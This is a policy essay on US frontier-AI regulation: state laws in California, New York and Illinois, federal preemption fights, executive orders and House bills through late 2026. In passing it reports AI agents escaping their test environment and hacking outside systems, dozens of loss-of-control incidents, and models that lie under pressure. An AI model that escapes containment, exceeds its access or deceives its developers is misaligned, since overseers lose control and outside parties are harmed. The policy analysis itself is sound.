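In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York's legislators had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

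Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and took most of their new text from California law. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

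The rewrite also based the definition of a large company on revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. As in California, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue is therefore not subject to the most extensive duties.

New York kept some provisions that differ from California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the office may accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's.

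Illinois then added the audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. He said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", Capitol News Illinois reported. Starting in 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Supporters of the earlier state laws had tried and failed to get an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The act also stops cities and counties from writing their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a restriction that companies like.

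The last column of this table shows which camp each choice mostly satisfied:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Whom it satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Models covered** | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Safety advocates, who wanted duties tied to the model |
| **Companies with the fullest duties** | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Investors, because start-ups escape most duties |
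| **Catastrophic risk** | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Closely follows California | Same as California | Investors, because the bar is high |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Similar | Similar | Both, since the company writes its own framework but must follow it |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency | Safety advocates |
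| **Outside audits** | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | Safety advocates in Illinois, investors elsewhere |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Investors |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | Attorney general | Investors, who feared private lawsuits |
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except audits | |

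A catastrophic risk must also involve a listed kind of incident. The list in Illinois's SB 315 begins with expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. California's list also includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

The penalties are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. In the earlier example, a $200 million precaution became the cheaper choice only when the company faced a fine of roughly $180 million. A state could fine a company for several violations at once, but it would take a great many to reach that amount. Developers may well worry more about bad publicity than about the fines.

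### The break-in that nobody had to report

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, seven months after the law took effect, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Pho, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

This is because SB 53 defines losing control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents physically hurt nobody. The act also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it to California.

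Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had recorded by August 12, officials would have learned of it by about August 15 rather than September 10, when OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented either break-in, because a company can take reasonable care and still misjudge how well it has contained an agent.

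Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's new whistleblower protections. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

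Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all published safety frameworks. Critics complain that xAI's is cursory. Under the version it published in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI could deploy a model that lied up to half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are.

Holding companies to their own safety promises gives them an incentive to promise less. A company that delivers nine of ten promised safeguards breaks the law, even if a competitor that promised and delivered only three complies. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did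 not apply to that model. Whoever was right, the dispute gave developers a reason to write vaguer promises.

Regulators can reduce the problem by setting a minimum level of detail for the frameworks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California's main remaining choices include how detailed the frameworks must be and how the state should sort through incident reports. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which seems more urgent than the frameworks' level of detail after the Hugging Face case.

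### Who pays the auditor

Illinois's audits may expose companies that ignore their own frameworks. But each company will choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

There is good evidence that it matters who hires and pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that audited their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could copy most of this design without changing what its auditors look for, but rechecking their work would be harder because judging a safety framework is harder than measuring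 smoke.

An auditor that takes no fee from a company may still depend on it in other ways. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI, but few nonprofits could pay that much each time a company needed investigating.

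California has started to build an AI auditing profession before requiring anyone to use auditors. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to certify independent verification organizations by January 2028. These are private auditors that check a developer's safety practices under public rules. CIO Dive reports that he also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws partly address the objection that too few qualified auditors exist, but California may not have certified any by the time Illinois's audits start.

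### California sues OpenAI under older law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint relies on two parts of general law: the state's Unfair Competition Law and the old doctrine of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

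Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

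The suit is some of the best evidence so far for the existing-law position. The state was able to use general law to pursue an incident that its frontier law did not require OpenAI to report. Besides money, Bonta is seeking a court order to change how OpenAI works, which could prevent later harm.

The possible penalty depends heavily on how a judge counts. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of them, the total would be

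80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If the judge instead counted every customer OpenAI misled, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. No developer could have predicted which figure would apply, so this gives companies poor guidance on how much to spend on containing their agents.

Bonta does not think general law is enough. In December he said he was backing a new frontier bill partly to address the problems behind his lawsuit. He also said his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). If he wins a penalty against a developer for violating its framework, other developers will learn how closely they must follow theirs.

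### The bills of December 2026

Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7, the first day of California's new session. Its sponsors include Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The two groups also sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of that bill.

Becker wants to limit recursive self-improvement. His bill would cap the share of computing power a company can use for it and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly figures on how much computing power they use for safety and for new capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify them. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest.

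Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) adds that the office could also delay the internal use of a new model if AI were advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. None of the three enacted laws grants a similar power. SB 1047 would have let a developer train and release any model whose risks it had reasonably controlled, but Becker's proposal would slow down even companies that had taken every proper precaution.

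The cap will be hard to define. If self-improvement includes all the computing used when a company's engineers have its newest model write nearly all of their code, including code for the next model, a cap could halt ordinary engineering. But a company could avoid a cap that covered only fully automated research by keeping one person nominally in charge. The monthly reports would be useful even if legislators dropped the cap, because they would show outsiders how much of the work AI was doing.

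Other California proposals overlap with Becker's:

- Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed a temporary pause on developing self-improving AI.
- The package announced that day would also ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).
- The Assure Act would put third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, as Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports.

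Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to sign any of them.

### States that regulate use

Utah has come closest to putting the existing-law position into statute. Under its 2024 AI act, a company that breaks the state's consumer protection laws cannot blame generative AI as a defense. Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to adopt much the same principle. Texas passed a broader act in 2025 that forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Because the Texas act depends on intent, it would be hard to apply to a break-in that the AI's developer or deployer didn't want.

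Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination set rules for AI use that applied before any harm occurred. It required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used such AI also had to assess the risks and tell people when it was involved in a decision. A bank, for example, would have had to check its lending tool even if no applicant had complained.

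Investors say they prefer rules on use to rules on development, but many of them also disliked Colorado's law, which regulated use. It applied to employers, landlords and hospitals, most of which have never trained a model, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of wealthy developers. A rule on use can burden a typical start-up much more than SB 53 does.

Colorado's legislators postponed the state's AI law from February to June 2026. On April 9, xAI sued to block it on constitutional grounds (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). In May the legislators replaced it with a narrower act that drops the duty of reasonable care. The new act mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system affects an important decision, explain unfavorable results and offer a human review. It takes effect in January 2027, as do the frontier laws of New York and Illinois.

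## The White House and the fight over overriding state law

If Congress barred states from regulating how companies develop AI and passed no rules of its own, no law would require a frontier developer to test a model or publish a safety framework. Fraud, negligence and civil rights law would still apply. Because this outcome would give the existing-law camp most of what it wants without having to win an argument about safety, the dispute shifted from what the rules should contain to who may make them.

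Andreessen Horowitz openly connects the question of who regulates AI to how it should be regulated. In the firm's recorded discussion *Who Regulates AI?*, its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, said that in some senses "the who determines the appropriate how".

### One national market or fifty sets of rules

A developer trains one model and offers it in every state, so the model has to satisfy every state's law. Supporters of preemption call the result a patchwork. According to Insurance Journal, David Sacks complained in December 2025 of "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" and said this would be hard on start-ups.

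The cost of a patchwork depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. Suppose a start-up pays $40,000 a year to comply with one state's AI law. Twenty unrelated laws would cost it $800,000. If nineteen states copied the first law, and each copy added only $2,000 of paperwork, the total would be

$40,000 + 19 × $2,000 = $78,000.

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, and they exempt start-ups from most requirements. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for laws on the use of AI in hiring or lending, but Andreessen Horowitz would leave those to the states.

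Supporters of preemption also object that state AI rules let one state's voters govern everyone else. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) points out that developers do not train a separate model for each state, so a state rule on training changes the model the whole country uses. Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, told Andreessen Horowitz that California may set its own speed limits but should not redesign the engine of every car.

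California has set its own emissions standards for new cars since the 1960s, and carmakers have often met them nationwide. However, the Clean Air Act requires the state to get federal permission for those standards. The example supports Frazier's view that Congress should decide, but it also shows that Congress can let one state go first.

Defenders of state laws answer that nobody else is providing safeguards. Scott Wiener called safety rules "a core pillar of state law for decades". Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz replied, in effect, that Congress's slowness does not give states more power. That is correct, but a state can already legislate for its own territory unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it.

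Many state officials would welcome federal rules, but that doesn't mean they would agree to give up state ones. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

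### What the Constitution forbids without Congress

Preemption comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem describes three kinds:

- Express preemption, where Congress states which state laws it is overriding.
- Conflict preemption, where a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law undermines the purpose of the federal one.
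- Field preemption, where federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room for the states.

All three need a federal law, but Kedem adds that that law does not have to cover the same subject as the state law it overrides. Congress could therefore block state transparency laws without requiring any transparency itself. However, while Congress can forbid certain state laws, it cannot order states to pass laws or make their officials enforce federal ones.

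Without a federal law, opponents of state AI rules have to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has not acted. A state law usually fails if it favors local businesses over outsiders. A law that treats both alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

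The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The ban applied wherever the farm was. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and their owners argued that California was regulating the whole country's pork industry. All nine justices refused to strike down a state law merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

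Frazier argues that AI is different because a pork company can keep the pigs it raises for California separate, but a developer cannot separate the Californian part of a training run. On this reading, courts could still strike down state rules on training under *Ross*.

The other reading is that *Ross* protects laws like SB 53. The pork producers also argued that separating the meat was impractical for many of them, and they still lost. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and it mainly requires them to publish documents, which they can do without retraining their models. Even a rule about safeguards might not change the model for everyone, because a developer can add a filter or withhold the model in just one state.

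The second reading is more convincing for disclosure laws, but *Ross* was a close decision. On the question of burdens and benefits, California won by five votes to four. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, gave California its majority because she did not think judges could weigh money against concern for animals. Six justices thought courts could still weigh such burdens in a suitable case.

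A strict rule on development, such as Senator Josh Becker's proposed cap on computing for self-improving AI, could therefore fail a legal challenge that SB 53 would survive. If a company does that computing in Texas, California would be limiting work outside its borders and would have to show that the safety benefit to Californians justified the limit.

### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans made the first attempt at preemption by putting a ten-year moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. They could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but few AI-specific ones.

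Republicans chose that bill because the Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority. But under the Byrd rule, senators can remove provisions that have little to do with the budget. In June the Senate Commerce Committee tried to satisfy the rule by requiring states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted broadband grants.

Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quoted the law professor Gabriel Weil, who called the new money "a fig leaf" and expected the Senate's parliamentarian to rule against it. The parliamentarian allowed it, but the moratorium had few supporters left. Its opponents ranged from Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right to Elizabeth Warren on the left, and 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, had asked Congress to drop it.

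Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium, then backed out. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they knew they had lost.

Andreessen Horowitz had supported the moratorium. Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times op-ed, as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. He warned that without a federal plan, the country would have neither state action nor a national policy. He did not object to preemption as such, and wanted a national transparency standard that could then replace state laws on the subject.

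### The December 2025 order

Republicans tried again that December and failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill. Trump signed an executive order instead on December 11, after months of lobbying that Insurance Journal says OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz led. An order cannot override a state statute, so this one looked for other ways to put pressure on the states. The text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump directed that:

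- the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws
- the Commerce Department publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and deny the states concerned part of their remaining broadband money
- other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants
- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones
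- the FTC explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs"

Each of these has a legal weakness. Agencies can attach only the conditions that Congress allows, and in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court said that conditions on federal money should relate to the money's purpose. That is probably why Trump told Commerce to explain how state AI laws threaten broadband. The FCC regulates communications, so it would have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models. The FTC's theory does not apply to SB 53, because publishing a safety framework does not alter a model's answers.

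The First Amendment may be a more serious threat to frontier laws. Trump told Commerce to identify laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Courts readily let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients. But a safety framework also contains the company's opinions about risk, which gives a challenger more grounds to contest a law that requires one.

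In the order, the administration promised not to ask Congress to preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. The promise covered only the proposed legislation, and nothing in the order stopped the task force from suing over such laws.

Sacks said the lawsuits would target the most burdensome laws and called Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination "probably the most excessive". He was unsure whether the administration would sue California or New York. Wiener promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order.

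### The framework of March 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the administration sent to Congress on March 20, is the clearest official statement of the existing-law position. Under its recommendations, states could not regulate AI development or make it much harder for people to use AI for things that are legal without it. They would keep their general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and could still decide where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI.

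Under the administration's proposal, Congress would not replace the overridden state rules with equivalent federal ones. The administration asked Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. On frontier models, it asked only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand them and plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers. The proposal would not require developers to test models, report incidents or allow outside audits.

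In other areas, the administration was willing to act before harm occurred. It wanted services that minors are likely to use to check ages and include features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. Its "national standard" therefore had substantive provisions for chatbots used by teenagers but almost none for models that could help someone black out a city.

### Suing the states

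The Justice Department's first major intervention was in Colorado. On April 24, 2026, it joined xAI's suit against the state's discrimination law, the only state law named in Trump's December order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between racial groups and between the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not rely on the Commerce Clause.

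Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to block it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. A judge made the pause official on April 27, and it covered any violation up to 14 days after the court's decision on whether to block the law, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). Legislators replaced the law in May. The administration had gotten rid of its main target, but the case left the constitutional question open. In July a new federal proposal against state AI laws still cited Colorado's repealed law, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

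The second case concerns a Minnesota law that made websites and apps liable for up to $500,000 if they let users create fake nude images of people with AI, whether or not the company knew. xAI sued in July on free speech grounds. The Justice Department took no position on blocking the law, but argued that it went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

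A federal judge twice refused to block the law, the second time on September 4, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). But an appeals court sided with xAI and put the law on hold, according to *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* (CBS News).

These cases have little bearing on SB 53, which does not address racial differences or sexual images. But the Minnesota case shows how hard it is to leave AI development to Congress and AI use to the states. Making a fake nude picture of a neighbor is plainly a harmful use, but Minnesota enforces its ban against the company that provides the tool, and the March framework would stop states from penalizing developers for what other people do with their models.

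### How Mythos divided Trump's allies

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, less than three weeks after the White House had asked Congress for almost no frontier rules. Because of the model's hacking ability, officials became convinced that the government needed to see such models before they came out. By May they had drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

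Trump postponed the signing on May 21, when technology executives were already on their way to the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all called him to object, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make the testing mandatory. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced models, so they had a commercial reason to dislike a 90-day review.

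Other supporters of Trump wanted the government to go further. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other loyalists had just signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79 percent favored government testing and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is a reason to treat its numbers with some caution. But Kahn notes that other polls also show most Republicans are worried about AI's effect on jobs.

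Officials also disagreed among themselves. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested a system like the FDA's, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves.

### The June order and the secret framework

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, twelve days after the postponement. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the earlier draft as nearly identical. The main change was a shorter preview period, cut from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this "a minor win" for the technology industry in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought Sacks had delayed the order without changing much of it,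 and that the industry still feared mandatory testing.

The order favored the intelligence agencies. According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of tests. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The tests measure hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Developers cannot see the whole test in advance, although agencies may share their assessments.

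The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary system. Before they finished, the administration forced Fable 5 offline and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Having just seen Fable 5 taken offline, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as mandatory. It received approval for a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the limited one.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agrees with Londoño that the government is in effect licensing models. The progressive think tank's strongest point is that unpublished criteria leave room for favoritism. An administration could give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and refuse the other's, or hold up a company whose competitor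 the president's family had invested in. The think tank does not claim that either has happened.

The administration that wanted to stop states from regulating AI development was now controlling releases more tightly than any state law did. This divided the technology investors who had backed Trump's policy. Sacks wanted to return to the pro-innovation strategy of 2025. Venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish" for AI companies, because investors would pay less for a developer whose best product the government might delay. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A published rule, even a stricter one, may be better for an investor like Pincus than an unwritten one.

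In October Trump set up a four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the Justice Department followed in November with a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. Andreessen Horowitz had long asked for this kind of enforcement. The department's AI task force from the previous winter existed only to challenge state laws.

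### What each side wants in exchange for preemption

Both camps would accept a single national rule for frontier models under some conditions:

| | When federal law should override state law | What states would keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Andreessen Horowitz** | Whenever a state regulates how developers build models | Laws against harmful uses within the state |
| **White House, March 2026** | When a state regulates development or imposes "undue burdens" | General laws, zoning and their own use of AI |
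| **Frazier, 2025** | For three years at first, with waivers for some states | Laws on local uses, and general law such as product liability |
| **Anthropic, June 2025** | Once a national transparency standard exists | Narrow transparency laws until then |
| **Anthropic, June 2026** | Once Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework | Their frontier laws until then |

Andreessen Horowitz thinks the Constitution leaves the regulation of AI development to Congress, whether or not Congress acts. For Anthropic, whether federal law should override state rules depends on what the federal law contains. In June 2026, it told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

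If Congress passed a strong law, the two sides could agree that states should not regulate frontier development. They disagree about what should happen if Congress continues to pass nothing. Under Andreessen Horowitz's plan, a developer would then have no frontier-specific duties, while under Anthropic's it would still have to comply with SB 53 and the laws modeled on it.

The default also affects bargaining. Developers that dislike state laws have a reason to support a federal law if it is the only way to replace them. If Congress preempts first and promises to write safety rules later, they can oppose the rules. Frazier's plan partly addresses this problem by ending preemption after three years unless Congress renews it, although three years is a long time given how fast AI has been improving.

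Anthropic's condition is useful only if the company sticks to it. The bill it circulated in October would have overridden state frontier laws in exchange for a federal law weaker than Anthropic's own June framework.

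## The frontier AI bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that tried to give each camp what it wanted most. It combined federal safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Trahan wanted closer oversight of AI companies, and the news about Mythos persuaded her to make a deal. By December the deal had failed, and Trahan was sponsoring a version that kept the federal duties but allowed stronger state laws.

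### The trade in the June draft

The draft ran to 269 pages, many of them on subjects such as school lessons and labor statistics. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also have had to report serious incidents and let independent verification organizations check their work. CAISI, with a budget of up to $100 million a year, would have licensed these organizations and written the detailed rules.

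Bullock thinks the rulemaking power mattered most. Illinois requires audits that follow generally accepted practices, but no agency there has clear authority to define those practices. CAISI could have set minimum standards and revoked the licenses of lenient auditors. Bullock also argues that the federal government needs years of practice to regulate something this complex, so it should start before an emergency.

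The draft had gaps. It did not apply to developers with $50 million or less in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no products would have had no duties. No agency could veto a release, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Bullock adds that developers had to hire an auditor and open their records, but it was unclear whether they had to act on the auditor's findings.

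In return for these duties, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group, said this turned the "floor on state AI legislation" into a "federal ceiling", which would prevent states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. ARI ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. The industry group NetChoice objected to the audits.

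House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock asked which other bill did. Andy Jung works at TechFreedom, a technology policy group that generally favors light regulation. His *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) used the episode to argue that nobody would override state AI laws without a deal between the parties, even with the White House and the courts involved.

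### The dispute over "specifically regulating"

The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

Laws of general application would have survived, including the fraud, consumer protection, civil rights, negligence and product liability laws that make up most of what the existing-law camp relies on. A family could still have sued a developer for training a chatbot carelessly, because negligence law applies to every business. States could also have kept regulating what happens after deployment.

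Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data. However, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state laws such as Illinois's.

The harder cases are laws on use that a company can obey only by changing how it trains its models. For example, a state might forbid chatbots to discuss sex with children. If a filter on the finished product is enough to comply, the law regulates deployment and survives, but if the company has to retrain the model, a court might decide that the state is regulating development.

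No federal statute has used the phrase "specifically regulating" to preempt state law, so judges would have to compare it with similar wording. Bullock considers it narrower than "relating to", which could cover any state law that mentions AI, but broader than "expressly regulates", the wording in the federal law on spam email. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, since states could otherwise avoid preemption through clever drafting. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

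On that reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Texas's 2025 AI act and the law that replaced Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination. He was unsure about state laws that protect children from chatbots. In *US Federal*, DLA Piper was more confident that laws on companion chatbots would survive. Because experienced lawyers disagreed about the draft's effect on those laws, child safety groups had good reason to oppose it.

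Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not written yet, since the ban would have run through 2029. He proposed a narrower trade, in which Congress would override state rules only on subjects the federal law covered. The bill the sponsors introduced in July came close to that.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members, two from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, just after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Erin Houchin, one of the Republicans, called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office.

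The sponsors kept the draft's safety rules and dropped most of the rest, including protections for whistleblowers. They gave the regulator's job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
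| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | A public safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
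| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

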